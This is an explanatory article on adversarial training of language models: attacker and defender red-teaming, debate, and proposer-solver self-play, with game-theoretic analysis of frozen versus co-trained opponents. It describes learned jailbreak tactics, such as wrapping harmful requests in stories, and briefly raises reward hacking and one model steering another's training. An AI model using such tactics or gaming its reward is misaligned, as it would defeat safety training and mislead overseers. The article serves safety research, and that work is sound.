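# Frozen and Co-trained Opponents in Language-Model Red-Teaming, Debate and Self-Play

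## What it means to train one language model against another

Training one language model against another means using one model's output to determine what the other learns. For example, an attacker model writes prompts meant to draw harmful text out of a chatbot, and the chatbot learns from the prompts that succeeded. In other set-ups, two models argue over a question before a judge, or one model writes mathematics problems and a second improves by solving them. Developers use these methods for safety training, for teaching reasoning and for red-teaming, the search for a model's failures before outsiders find them. The older method uses a fixed set of prompts, which someone has to write and which doesn't change as the model improves. An opponent model can write new prompts, and developers can either train it too or keep it frozen.

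### Weights, rewards and updates

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to turn a piece of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). To produce a reply, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can lead to many different replies, some more likely than others. Training changes the weights and so changes which replies are likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training.

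In reinforcement learning, a model produces text and receives a score for it, called the reward. An update then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. An episode is one complete exchange, with the reward given at the end. The judge is whatever supplies the reward, which can be a person, a small classifier, a large model with a scoring rubric, or a program that runs code and checks the output.

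One common update rule is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, use it at Microsoft to train attackers and defenders. They run several attempts at the same request and compare the rewards with one another:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result is called the advantage, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. Suppose an attacker makes eight attempts, of which two succeed and earn 1 and six fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the wording of the successes more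 likely and that of the failures less likely. If the opponent is so strong that all eight attempts fail, or so weak that all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request.

Most recipes also penalise a model for drifting too far from a reference model, usually its own starting checkpoint. The reference model is also frozen, but it is not an opponent because it takes no part in the exchange.

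### One episode from seed to reward

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a system called Self-RedTeam. Each episode starts from a seed, which is a plain request from a dataset. Half the seeds are harmful ("develop a program that deletes government files") and half are benign but resemble harmful ones ("develop a program that reads public government files"). The attacker is told to rewrite harmful seeds to be stealthier while keeping their intent, and benign seeds to look suspicious while remaining innocent. Without the benign seeds, the defender could win every episode by refusing every request.

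In one example, the seed concerns exploiting vulnerable people for gain. The attacker first writes reasoning that the defender never sees, then a request for a scheme that poses as a recruitment platform and cheats people who have lost their jobs. The defender also writes private reasoning, then replies that this looks like a scam and that real recruiters do not ask applicants to invest money.

The judge is WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter classifier. It gives yes-or-no labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The rewards are calculated from these labels using two fixed amounts, $r_h$ for harm and $r_f$ for refusal.

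| Request | Reply | Defender receives | Attacker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $+r_h + r_f$ | $-r_h - r_f$ |
| Harmful | Harmful compliance | $-r_h - r_f$ | $+r_h + r_f$ |
| Harmful | Harmless, but no refusal | $+r_h - r_f$ | $-r_h + r_f$ |
| Benign | Harmless answer | $+r_h + r_f$ | $-r_h - r_f$ |
| Benign | Refusal | $+r_h - r_f$ | $-r_h + r_f$ |

In every row, the two rewards add up to zero. Separately, both models get a small bonus or penalty depending on whether they kept their reasoning apart from their answer. The attacker gets another depending on whether its rewrite preserved the intent of the seed.

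Liu and colleagues call the reply about the recruitment scheme a helpful refusal, although it contains a warning but no explicit refusal. If the judge labels it a refusal, the defender's reward comes from the first row of the table; if not, the reward comes from the third row and is lower. Much of what either model learns depends on such labels.

Finally, the training program collects a batch of such episodes, computes advantages separately for the attacker's texts and the defender's, and updates the weights. The update makes the attacker's successful rewrites and the defender's successful replies more likely.

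### What freezing removes, and for how long

When the trainer freezes the defender, the defender still answers requests, the judge still labels the answers, and the attacker still receives rewards, but the trainer no longer updates the defender. The defender's distribution of replies to a given request stays the same, so a given attack earns the same average reward after a thousand episodes as it did at the start. When the defender also learns, that average no longer stays fixed. The same rewrite of a request may earn a high reward at step 50 and nothing at step 150.

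A frozen opponent still reacts within an episode, but it carries nothing over to the next one. In the longer attacks that Bullwinkel and colleagues train, attacker and defender exchange up to three turns, and the frozen defender answers each prompt in light of the earlier ones. For comparison, Liu and colleagues train a defender on a fixed dataset of attacks, which cannot react to the defender's replies.

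Freezing can also last for different lengths of time, as it does in the Microsoft pipeline. The attacker first trains for 200 steps (a step being one round of episodes and updates) against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which stays frozen throughout. A trained attacker then faces a smaller defender for up to 500 steps. The two take turns learning, starting with the attacker, and each is frozen for ten steps while the other learns. In one comparison, Bullwinkel and colleagues shorten the turns to a single step. Self-RedTeam doesn't alternate, since each update uses both attacker and defender texts. Its weights are still fixed while a batch of episodes runs, because the program generates the whole batch from one copy of the weights before updating them.

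Calling an opponent "frozen" therefore requires saying for how long. An opponent is fully frozen if it never updates during a run. In co-training, both sides update during the run, either together or in turns. A run in which the defender pauses for ten steps is still co-training, because the defender's next version will have learned from the attacks made during the pause. Strictly, self-play means that a model plays against copies of itself or plays both roles, as in Self-RedTeam, but some authors use the term for any co-training.

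### The three common pairings

**Attacker and defender.** The attacker's reward rises when the defender produces something harmful and, under some rules, also when the defender refuses a harmless request. The two models' rewards are directly opposed on this part, but their total rewards need not be. In the Microsoft work, for example, half of each defender batch consists of benign requests, which earn the defender reward for being helpful and don't affect the attacker's reward. *MAGIC* (2026) alternates between freezing the attacker and freezing the defender. *DACE* (2026) also alternates, starting with the attacker, and mixes old successful attacks into the defender's training.

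In a debate, two models address a judge and each earns reward by convincing it, so one side's win is the other's loss. The developer wants the judge to reach a better verdict than it would alone. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares a single speech by one debater, Alice, with versions in which her opponent, Bob, replies and in which Alice then rebuts him. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the judge is itself a model, and reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better.

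**Proposer and solver.** One model writes tasks and the other learns by attempting them. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) describes and builds on R-Zero, a system for mathematical reasoning. In R-Zero, the frozen solver answers each new problem several times, and the proposer's reward is highest when those answers disagree most and low when they are all the same. The two models are only partly opposed, because the proposer is rewarded for problems the solver finds hard, and the solver needs problems of the right difficulty to improve. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, calls the loop "symbiotic" for this reason. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which pushes it towards harder ones.

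### Learning, shared weights and the judge

Descriptions of these systems often run together three choices that a developer can make independently.

The first choice is whether the opponent's weights change during training. Even a frozen opponent can produce output that adapts to the learner. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) freeze the model that writes the tasks. It generates tasks and varies them, the solver scores them, and a selection rule keeps the ones that suit the solver's current level. The tasks therefore change as the solver improves, while the task writer stays the same. The method also works with a task writer that the developer can access only through a paid interface and cannot train.

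Training setups also differ in whether the two roles share one set of weights. R-Zero's proposer and solver start from the same checkpoint and are then trained as separate models. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes coding tasks and solves them, and training improves it in both roles at once. When the roles share weights, an update meant for one also alters the other, so a developer who wants a fixed opponent has to keep a separate copy of the model.

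The judge can also either stay fixed or change during training. WildGuard and GPT-4.1 do not change while they score the attackers and defenders described above. In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge evolves along with the challenger (another name for the proposer) and the solver. R-Zero is an intermediate case. It has no trained judge, but its solver is rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers to a problem, so the standard of correctness changes whenever the solver does. A run can thus have a frozen opponent and a changing judge, or two learning models and a fixed judge, and the term "self-play" alone does not specify which.

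### Where the idea came from

Debate came first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems on questions too hard for them to judge directly. Two agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which agent said the most true and useful things. Both agents may defend the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They suggested training the agents by self-play, as developers had done for Go, in the hope of approaching a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

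Irving and colleagues' own experiment contained no learning debaters. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, one for the true digit and one for a false one, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The programs chose their pixels by searching through possible continuations, with 10,000 trial games per move. The judge had been trained beforehand on random pixels and was then held fixed. Training it together with the debaters would have required access to the truth during the game, which debate is supposed to do without. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen in debate. This supports the idea that an honest side has the advantage in a small game with strong play, but the experiment did not test whether two models would learn such play from each other.

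Red-teaming by reinforcement learning followed four years later, with one side frozen. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) prompted DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, to act as a chatbot. A second copy wrote questions for it, and a classifier estimated how likely each reply was to be offensive. Before reinforcement learning, 3.7% of the second copy's half a million questions drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning on the classifier's score, more than 40% of its questions did so in the most aggressive setting. Later papers call such a figure the attack success rate, though they calculate it in different ways. Here it is the share of replies that the classifier flags, while Bullwinkel and colleagues use the share of harmful objectives that a target fulfills.

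The trained question-writer had also become repetitive. In that same setting, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Because the chatbot's weights never changed, this kind of question kept working throughout training, and only a penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged the repetition. At the end of their paper, Perez and colleagues suggested training the two models jointly, as in generative adversarial networks, where an image generator and a detector of fakes improve against each other. They expected that repeatedly finding and fixing failures might make the target much more robust.

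Developers now routinely train both models together, but they also still freeze opponents, often within the same pipeline. When is a frozen opponent enough, or even better, and when should both sides learn? Joint training also raises the question of whether a model whose text helps determine the other's updates can steer what the other becomes, and whether it would ever gain by doing so.

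## Choosing between a fixed opponent, a learning one and a pool of past ones

A developer can train a model against a fixed opponent, against one that learns at the same time, or against a pool of past checkpoints from which the training program draws a new opponent for each episode. A fixed opponent leads the learner to a best response, the strategy that scores highest against that opponent. Two learners may approach an equilibrium, circle around it or move away from it. A pool leads to something close to a best response to the average past opponent.

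A game with two numbers can show the differences. Suppose a defender receives requests it cannot tell apart, some harmful and some harmless. It scores +1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and −1 for either mistake. Let $x$ be the share of requests it refuses minus the share it answers, so $x = 1$ means refusing everything and $x = -1$ answering everything. Let $y$, which the attacker chooses, be the share of requests that are harmful minus the share that are harmless. The defender's average score is then $xy$, which the defender tries to maximize and the attacker tries to minimize.

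The only Nash equilibrium is $(0, 0)$, where the defender refuses half the requests at random and half the requests are harmful. The defender scores 0 at $x = 0$ whatever the attacker does, but at any other $x$ some attacker can lower the score to $-|x|$.

### A fixed opponent

If the attacker is frozen at $y = 0.5$, three quarters of the requests are harmful and the defender's score is $0.5x$. Every increase in $x$ raises the score, so training takes $x$ to 1. If the defender started at $x = 0$, its reward rises from 0 to 0.5, but its worst-case score falls from 0 to −1, which it gets against an attacker that sends only harmless requests ($y = -1$).

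A better frozen opponent doesn't fix this. If the attacker is frozen at its equilibrium strategy, $y = 0$, the defender scores 0 for every $x$, so the reward doesn't favor $x = 0$ over $x = 1$.

A real chatbot often has an easier task because it reads each request before replying. If it can tell two attacks apart, it can learn a good reply to each. It faces the toy game's conflict when harmful and harmless requests look alike, or when training on one kind of request changes its replies to another. Attackers also overfit to fixed opponents, as Perez and colleagues' repetitive question-writer did.

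### Two learners

Now let both players learn by gradient steps, each moving its own number in the direction that improves its own score. The score $xy$ changes at rate $y$ as $x$ changes and at rate $x$ as $y$ changes. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 0.1\,x$$

From $(1, 0)$, one step leads to $(1, -0.1)$ and a second to $(0.99, -0.2)$. Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from $(0, 0)$ by $1 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$, so the distance itself grows by a factor of about 1.005. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves the general result that the players spiral outwards forever when $x$ and $y$ have no limits.

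In the bounded game, the limits stop the spiral. At the thirteenth step $y$ reaches −1, and from then on the pair circles the equilibrium about once every 64 steps, never closer to it than at the start. The defender drifts from refusing everything to answering everything and back. A developer who stops the run gets whatever $x$ the defender has at that moment.

Small changes to the update rule can alter the outcome. If the players take turns, so that the attacker reacts to the defender's new $x$, the distance stays between about 0.98 and 1.03 and the pair circles without spiralling out. Gidel and colleagues also analyse extrapolation, a look-ahead rule in which both players take a trial step, work out the best direction from there, and then move in that direction from their original position. In the toy game, this shrinks the squared distance by about 1% a step, and the pair spirals in to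 $(0, 0)$.

Even when the current strategies keep circling, their average over the run can approach the equilibrium. The usual measure of progress is the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response. In the toy game it equals $|x| + |y|$. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) prove that when players take turns updating with small steps, the gap of the averaged strategies shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. The result applies to zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every option some weight, as the toy game's does. For simultaneous updates the known rate is $1/\sqrt{T}$, and their computer-assisted worst-case calculations suggest that these updates converge no faster. Cutting the gap tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many steps when players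 take turns, and may take a hundred times as many when they update simultaneously.

Those results assume one small step per turn. If each side instead trains until it has a best response, the toy game jumps between extreme strategies. The defender refuses everything, so the attacker sends only harmless requests. The defender then learns to answer everything, the attacker switches to harmful requests, and the defender goes back to refusing everything. Each new checkpoint beats the opponent it trained against but loses to the next one. The cycle of attacking and patching that Liu and colleagues criticise in standard safety training alternates in the same way, but it need not return to earlier strategies if the defender can keep its old patches while learning new ones.

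### Fictitious play

The corner-to-corner cycle happens because each player forgets every opponent except the latest. In 1949 George Brown, in a report for the RAND Corporation, proposed a procedure in which players remember all of them. It became known as fictitious play after his published account of 1951. The players repeat these steps:

1. Each player keeps a record of the other's past moves.
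2. Each works out the average of those moves.
3. Each plays a best response to that average.
4. The new moves go into the records.

In the toy game, suppose both players open with +1 and an indifferent player repeats its last move. The attacker switches to −1 in round 2, and the defender follows in round 4, once the attacker's average has fallen below zero. After 7 rounds the averages are −0.14 for the defender and −0.71 for the attacker, a gap of 0.86. After 31 rounds the gap is 0.39, and after about 1,000 it is 0.06. The averages approach $(0, 0)$, but the individual moves never settle, since every move is still +1 or −1.

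Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that the averages approach equilibrium play in every zero-sum game with a finite number of options. Her proof uses induction on the size of the game. She divides the history into long blocks of rounds. If some option was never a best response during a block, the players were in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds, so the accumulated gap grew very little. If every option was a best response at some point in the block, all the options had nearly equal running totals, which keeps the accumulated gap below a fixed bound however many rounds came before. In both cases, the gap divided by the number of rounds goes to zero. Danskin (1981) extended the result in *Fictitious play for continuous games revisited* to games with a continuous range of moves and to players who find their best responses only approximately,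 as any trained model does.

Brown had the players update in turns, but most later theorists have them update at the same time, as Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. Robinson's proof covers both versions, and she noted that taking turns seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. Her theorem assumes a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Lloyd Shapley later found a non-zero-sum game with three options per player in which the averages never converge. They may also fail to converge for pairings such as proposer and solver, whose rewards are only partly opposed.

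Convergence can also be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$, which is about the rate in the toy game. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten options per player in which the gap shrinks only like $t^{-1/3}$, so a tenfold improvement takes a thousand times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) gives games in which the exponent is arbitrarily close to zero. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) shows that if a game has several equilibria, the averages may also keep moving among them without settling on one. With language models, each round of fictitious play means training a new best response, so even the thousand rounds of the toy game are infeasible.

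### From counting moves to training models

Brown's procedure treats each complete plan for a game as a single option. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of turns, so listing them all is impossible in a long game. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) replaces the list with machine learning. Each agent keeps its current best response and a model of its own average play. The agents play each other using a mixture of the two and store the games. Each agent then uses reinforcement learning on the stored games to find a better response to its opponents' average play, and supervised learning (imitating recorded examples) to update the model of its own average. The agents then repeat the process.

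The agent only ever finds an approximate best response, which is enough provided the errors shrink over time. Heinrich and colleagues argue that this is realistic because each new best response changes the average opponent less than the one before, so a solution from one round is nearly right for the next. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Self-play In Imperfect-information Games*, used neural networks for both the best-response and average strategies. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, their method approached an equilibrium while common reinforcement learning methods diverged.

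Later systems often replace the model of average play with the simplest kind of opponent pool. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they save checkpoints and pick one uniformly at random for each episode, which approximates the opponents' average play.

In the toy game, a defender that trains against a pool of past attackers learns a best response to their average, which is almost always $x = 1$ or $x = -1$. Any attacker that chooses the matching extreme beats it completely. The average of all the defenders trained along the way approaches the equilibrium, but the newest checkpoint alone is not guaranteed to. A developer who wants that average has to deploy a random mixture of checkpoints or, like Heinrich and colleagues, train a separate model to imitate it.

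### Choosing the weights in the pool

Two well-known game-playing systems of 2019 drew opponents from their pools with unequal weights. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, trained mostly against its latest version and otherwise against past versions chosen by a quality score. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, chose its opponents partly by how often each had beaten it.

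Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general procedure, policy-space response oracles, that leaves the weights open. A policy is a complete strategy, which for a neural network means a checkpoint. The procedure works like this:

1. Start with one policy for each player, for instance one that acts at random.
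2. Play every policy of one side against every policy of the other and record the average scores in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a weight for each policy in the pools.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against frozen opponents, drawn according to those weights.
5. Add the new policies to the pools, fill in the missing scores and go back to step 3.

Several older methods differ only in the weights of step 3:

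| Weights on the opponents | Name of the method | Result in the toy game |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the opponent that is still learning | Independent reinforcement learning | Circles near the edge, with simultaneous gradient steps |
| Everything on the newest finished checkpoint | Iterated best response | Jumps between the four corners |
| Equal weight on every past checkpoint | Fictitious play | Averages approach $(0, 0)$ slowly |
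| Equilibrium weights for the score table | Double oracle | Equal mix of both extremes after two rounds |

In the last row, both pools start with only +1. In round 1, the attacker adds −1, its best response to a defender that refuses everything, while the defender adds nothing because it has no better response than +1. The attacker should always play −1 in the enlarged payoff table, so the defender adds −1 in round 2. Both pools now contain both extremes, and the equilibrium of the two-by-two payoff table gives each extreme half the weight, for an average of exactly $(0, 0)$.

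Games with more options are harder for the double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues point out that it may have to discover every strategy before it finishes, as in rock-paper-scissors, where leaving out any move would be a mistake. They also warn that responses trained only against equilibrium opponents may fail in situations that those opponents never create, so their versions give every policy in the pool at least a small weight. Filling the table also takes a lot of computation, because twenty checkpoints a side make 400 pairings and each needs enough episodes for a reliable average.

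The procedure was partly a response to Lanctot and colleagues' finding that agents trained side by side can overfit to their training partners and then do badly with others. Co-training alone therefore does not protect against a narrow best response, since the learner may face only successive versions of the same opponent.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

In their work on Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for co-training. In their idealised game, a judge scores each exchange between −1 and 1. The defender tries to maximise the score, and the attacker tries to minimise it. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply at least 0, and a refusal exactly 0. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the judge rates the defender's reply to every possible prompt as safe.

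The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score at −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any alternative, so the defender's equilibrium score must also be −1. But the defender could refuse everything and score 0, so it would gain by changing only its own strategy, which cannot happen at an equilibrium.

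This argument depends on refusals carrying no penalty. In the toy game, wrongly refusing is penalized as much as wrongly answering, and the equilibrium defender answers half of the harmful requests, so equilibrium there has little to do with safety. Self-RedTeam's training rewards are closer to the theorem's assumptions but do not match them, because the reward for refusing depends on whether the request is harmful. The proof still applies to a defender that always complies with some harmful request, because harmful compliance earns less than any refusal.

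The proof also treats each prompt as having one reply, whereas a language model's replies vary. The same reasoning then shows only that the average score on each prompt cannot be negative. For example, if a safe and useful answer to a prompt scores 0.5, a defender that answers it safely nine times in ten and unsafely once in ten averages 0.35. An attacker looking for low scores has no reason to send that prompt, so nothing at the equilibrium forces the defender to improve. The full guarantee still holds for prompts on which no reply can score above 0, because even occasional unsafe replies would bring the average below 0.

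Safety on "every possible prompt" also requires an attacker that can produce all of them. The attacker in Self-RedTeam rewrites seed requests, and a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Liu and colleagues accept such a limit in an appendix, where they restate the result for a restricted set of attackers and claim safety only against those. If the attacker would never write prompts in some obscure encoding, the equilibrium doesn't constrain the defender's replies to them.

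### The defender that always refuses

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection by showing that a defender that refuses everything can also be part of an equilibrium. Suppose there are only two prompts, a request for a bomb recipe and a request for a bread recipe. The defender's best possible score on the bomb request is 0, which it gets by refusing. On the bread request, it scores 1 for a helpful reply and 0 for a refusal. If the attacker always asks about bombs and the defender refuses both requests, the defender cannot score above 0 on the only prompt it receives. The attacker gains nothing by asking about bread, because the defender would refuse that too and still score 0. Neither can improve by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

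A defender that refuses the bomb request and answers the bread request is in equilibrium with the same attacker. La Malfa and colleagues call this defender an oracle. Both defenders score 0 on everything the attacker sends, so the reward cannot distinguish them. The theorem relies on the assumption that refusing carries no penalty, and that assumption also allows the useless defender.

This objection applies only partly to the system that Liu and colleagues trained. Always refusing is an equilibrium only if the attacker never sends a request on which a helpful answer would earn a positive score. Self-RedTeam's benign seeds supply such requests, so a defender that refused everything would lose reward throughout training. La Malfa and colleagues' own measurements fit this. A three-billion-parameter model complied with 96.0% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests before Self-RedTeam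 training and 93.2% afterwards, which is some loss of usefulness but far from blanket refusal. Equilibrium alone would not keep the defender useful, so the developer has to design a supply of benign requests.

La Malfa and colleagues' other theoretical objection is to shared weights. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its strategy alone. With shared weights, a training step for the defender also affects the attacker, and how much depends on how far the two roles' gradients point in the same direction. The model can still behave differently in each role because it receives different instructions, but the optimiser no longer searches over separate changes for each player.

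### Does freezing one side void the guarantee?

Liu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that fixing either party "nullifies the safety guarantee." The worry is sound in practice when one attacker is frozen for a whole run. The defender learns to handle the prompts that this attacker sends often, and the toy game shows how badly it can then do against other attackers.

That claim is too strong in general. The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't cover how training reaches it, and Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that it does not guarantee convergence. A co-training run that has not reached an equilibrium therefore doesn't yet have a guarantee that it could lose. The two sides also don't have to learn at the same time to reach one. Policy-space response oracles train every new policy against frozen opponents, and fictitious play, which has a convergence proof, can run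 in the same way. In the toy game, simultaneous gradient steps with neither side frozen never reach the equilibrium. The deciding factor is whether new opponents eventually replace the frozen ones.

One permanently frozen attacker would be enough if it sent every possible prompt with some probability, however small. An exact best response to it would have to give the best available reply to every prompt, because any worse reply would lower the average score. A language model that samples its text nearly meets this condition, since it gives almost every string a tiny probability, but a prompt that turns up once in a trillion episodes has no effect on training. A learning attacker makes training more efficient by moving probability towards the prompts on which the current defender fails, so that those failures come up often enough to be corrected. Experiments are needed to measure how much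 this helps.

### Practical reasons to freeze an opponent

Freezing one side turns a two-player problem into an ordinary learning problem. Lanctot and colleagues explain that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm then applies, whereas many algorithms lose their convergence guarantees when the other players also learn. Freezing also suits a developer who wants to know before release how easily a particular model breaks, because the test should find a best response to that exact model.

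Frozen opponents also need less memory and computation. Training a model takes memory for gradients and the optimiser's records on top of the weights, while a frozen model only has to generate text. If a frozen attacker doesn't react to the defender's replies, it can write all its prompts before training begins, and the developer can reuse them in later runs. To avoid the computing demands of training two separate models, La Malfa and colleagues freeze one base model and train a small set of additional weights for each role, at most about 2% of the total in their largest model.

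A fixed opponent also makes runs easier to repeat and compare. If two training recipes face the same frozen attacker, a difference between the resulting defenders comes from the recipes or from chance. If each recipe trains its own attacker, one defender may look stronger only because its attacker was weaker.

Failures are also easier to trace against a frozen opponent. If the reward drops while the judge and the mix of tasks stay the same, the cause is the learner or random variation. When both sides learn, the defender may have become worse or the attacker better, and the reward curve looks the same either way. In the toy game, the score is 0 both at the equilibrium and at $(1, 0)$, where the defender refuses everything and the attacker has not yet begun to exploit that.

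## Red-teaming with one side frozen or both learning

Two studies have compared attackers trained against a frozen defender with attackers trained against a learning one. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, Liu and colleagues found that attackers facing a frozen defender came to rely on one dominant tactic, while co-trained attackers kept using several. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found a similar difference halfway through a run, but by the end both attackers were about equally repetitive. Repetition also matters for the defender, because training against only one kind of attack puts little pressure on it to improve against others. Only Liu and colleagues tested their defenders against outside attacks.

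### Self-RedTeam's arms

In the Self-RedTeam game, one model plays both attacker and defender for opposite rewards. Some of the starting requests are benign, so refusing everything lowers the defender's reward. Liu and colleagues ran the game on five models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a copy of that Llama model with its tendency to refuse removed. Each run lasted 200 steps and used plain requests from the public WildJailbreak dataset. The attacker rewrote half of the harmful requests and half of the benign ones, and the defender received the rest unchanged.

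They compared three ways of training:

- Attacker-only: the model learns to attack a fixed defender.
- Defender-only: the model learns to answer a fixed set of prompts.
- Self-play: the model learns both roles at once.

Some runs add supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 example answers that the model itself wrote before training, which is meant to preserve its ordinary conversation. Another version of self-play leaves out the private reasoning that normally precedes each attack and answer.

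Liu and colleagues describe the defender-only arm as training on plain requests that no attacker has disguised, so no arm trains a defender against a frozen attacker model. The attacker-only arm is therefore the only direct test of freezing the opponent.

### One dominant tactic against a fixed defender

To see which tactics the attackers had learned, Liu and colleagues took about 250 attacks each from the last ten steps of an attacker-only run and a self-play run, all written from the same seeds. GPT-4o compared each seed with its rewrite and picked the main tactic from a published list of 35. In the attacker-only run, where the defender was fixed, 214 of 248 attacks (86.3%) mainly wrapped the request in a detailed story or setting. In the self-play run, the most common tactic was toning the request down with more nuanced wording (29.8%), followed by the story tactic (27.6%) and merely implying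 the harm (24.4%).

A single number can summarize such a spread. If $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$, the effective number of tactics is

$$2^H, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The measure equals 4 when four tactics are equally common and falls towards 1 as one of them becomes dominant. It was 1.9 for the attacker-only run and 4.6 for self-play. On benign seeds alone, the values were closer, at about 3.3 and 4.9.

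The attacker-only model turned unrelated seeds into variants of a "disinformation campaign", and its diversity fell steadily through training. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by similarity in meaning. The attacker-only model also drifted from its task, as the share of its rewrites that kept the seed's intent fell to around 60%.

Liu and colleagues also compare the attacks' perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. They report 24.7 for self-play attacks and 8.6 for attacker-only ones. But their appendix lists the 8.6 under the untrained model, so the comparison shows only that training changed the attacks, not whether the defender should be frozen.

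The learning defender alone doesn't explain the variety either. Self-play without private reasoning also trained against a learning defender, but its attacks were the least varied of all, even less varied than those of the attacker-only model.

Shared weights complicate the comparison further, since training as a defender can change how the model attacks. The effect is clear in Llama 3.1, where the attacker refused to write 25.3% of the attacks, whereas the Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11%. So the self-play attacker differs from the attacker-only one both in facing an opponent that learns and in being trained to defend as well.

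### Tava's three arms

Tava, who works at Microsoft, gives the attacker and the defender separate weights, as does AdvGame, a system from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025). Tava's attacker is Qwen2.5-14B and the defender is Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. One iteration works as follows:

1. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, 1,536 in all.
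2. The defender answers them, and a classifier decides whether each attack succeeded.
3. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0.
4. The attacker gets a GRPO update based on at most 512 of the attacks.

In the co-trained arm, the defender trains after every second iteration using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers. For a successful attack, the update makes a short refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. The training also includes pairs built from harmless requests, which make answering more likely relative to refusing. In the frozen arm, the defender never changes. A third arm co-trains both models but halves the attacker's learning rate.

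Tava measures diversity separately for each request. After every iteration the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it doesn't train on. A separate model converts each attack into a list of numbers, an embedding, such that texts with similar content lie close together. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between the attacks written for request $b$ after iteration $u$. The share of the original diversity that remains is then

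$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

ADR stands for attack diversity retention. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.5 means they are half as spread out.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Co-trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| ADR at iteration 24, newly written attacks | 0.516 | 0.562 | 0.714 |
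| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Share of attacks that succeed, iteration 12 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.163 |
| Share of attacks that succeed, iteration 24 | 0.837 | 0.673 | 0.534 |

The success rates in the table all refer to the untrained defender, so they are comparable across the arms.

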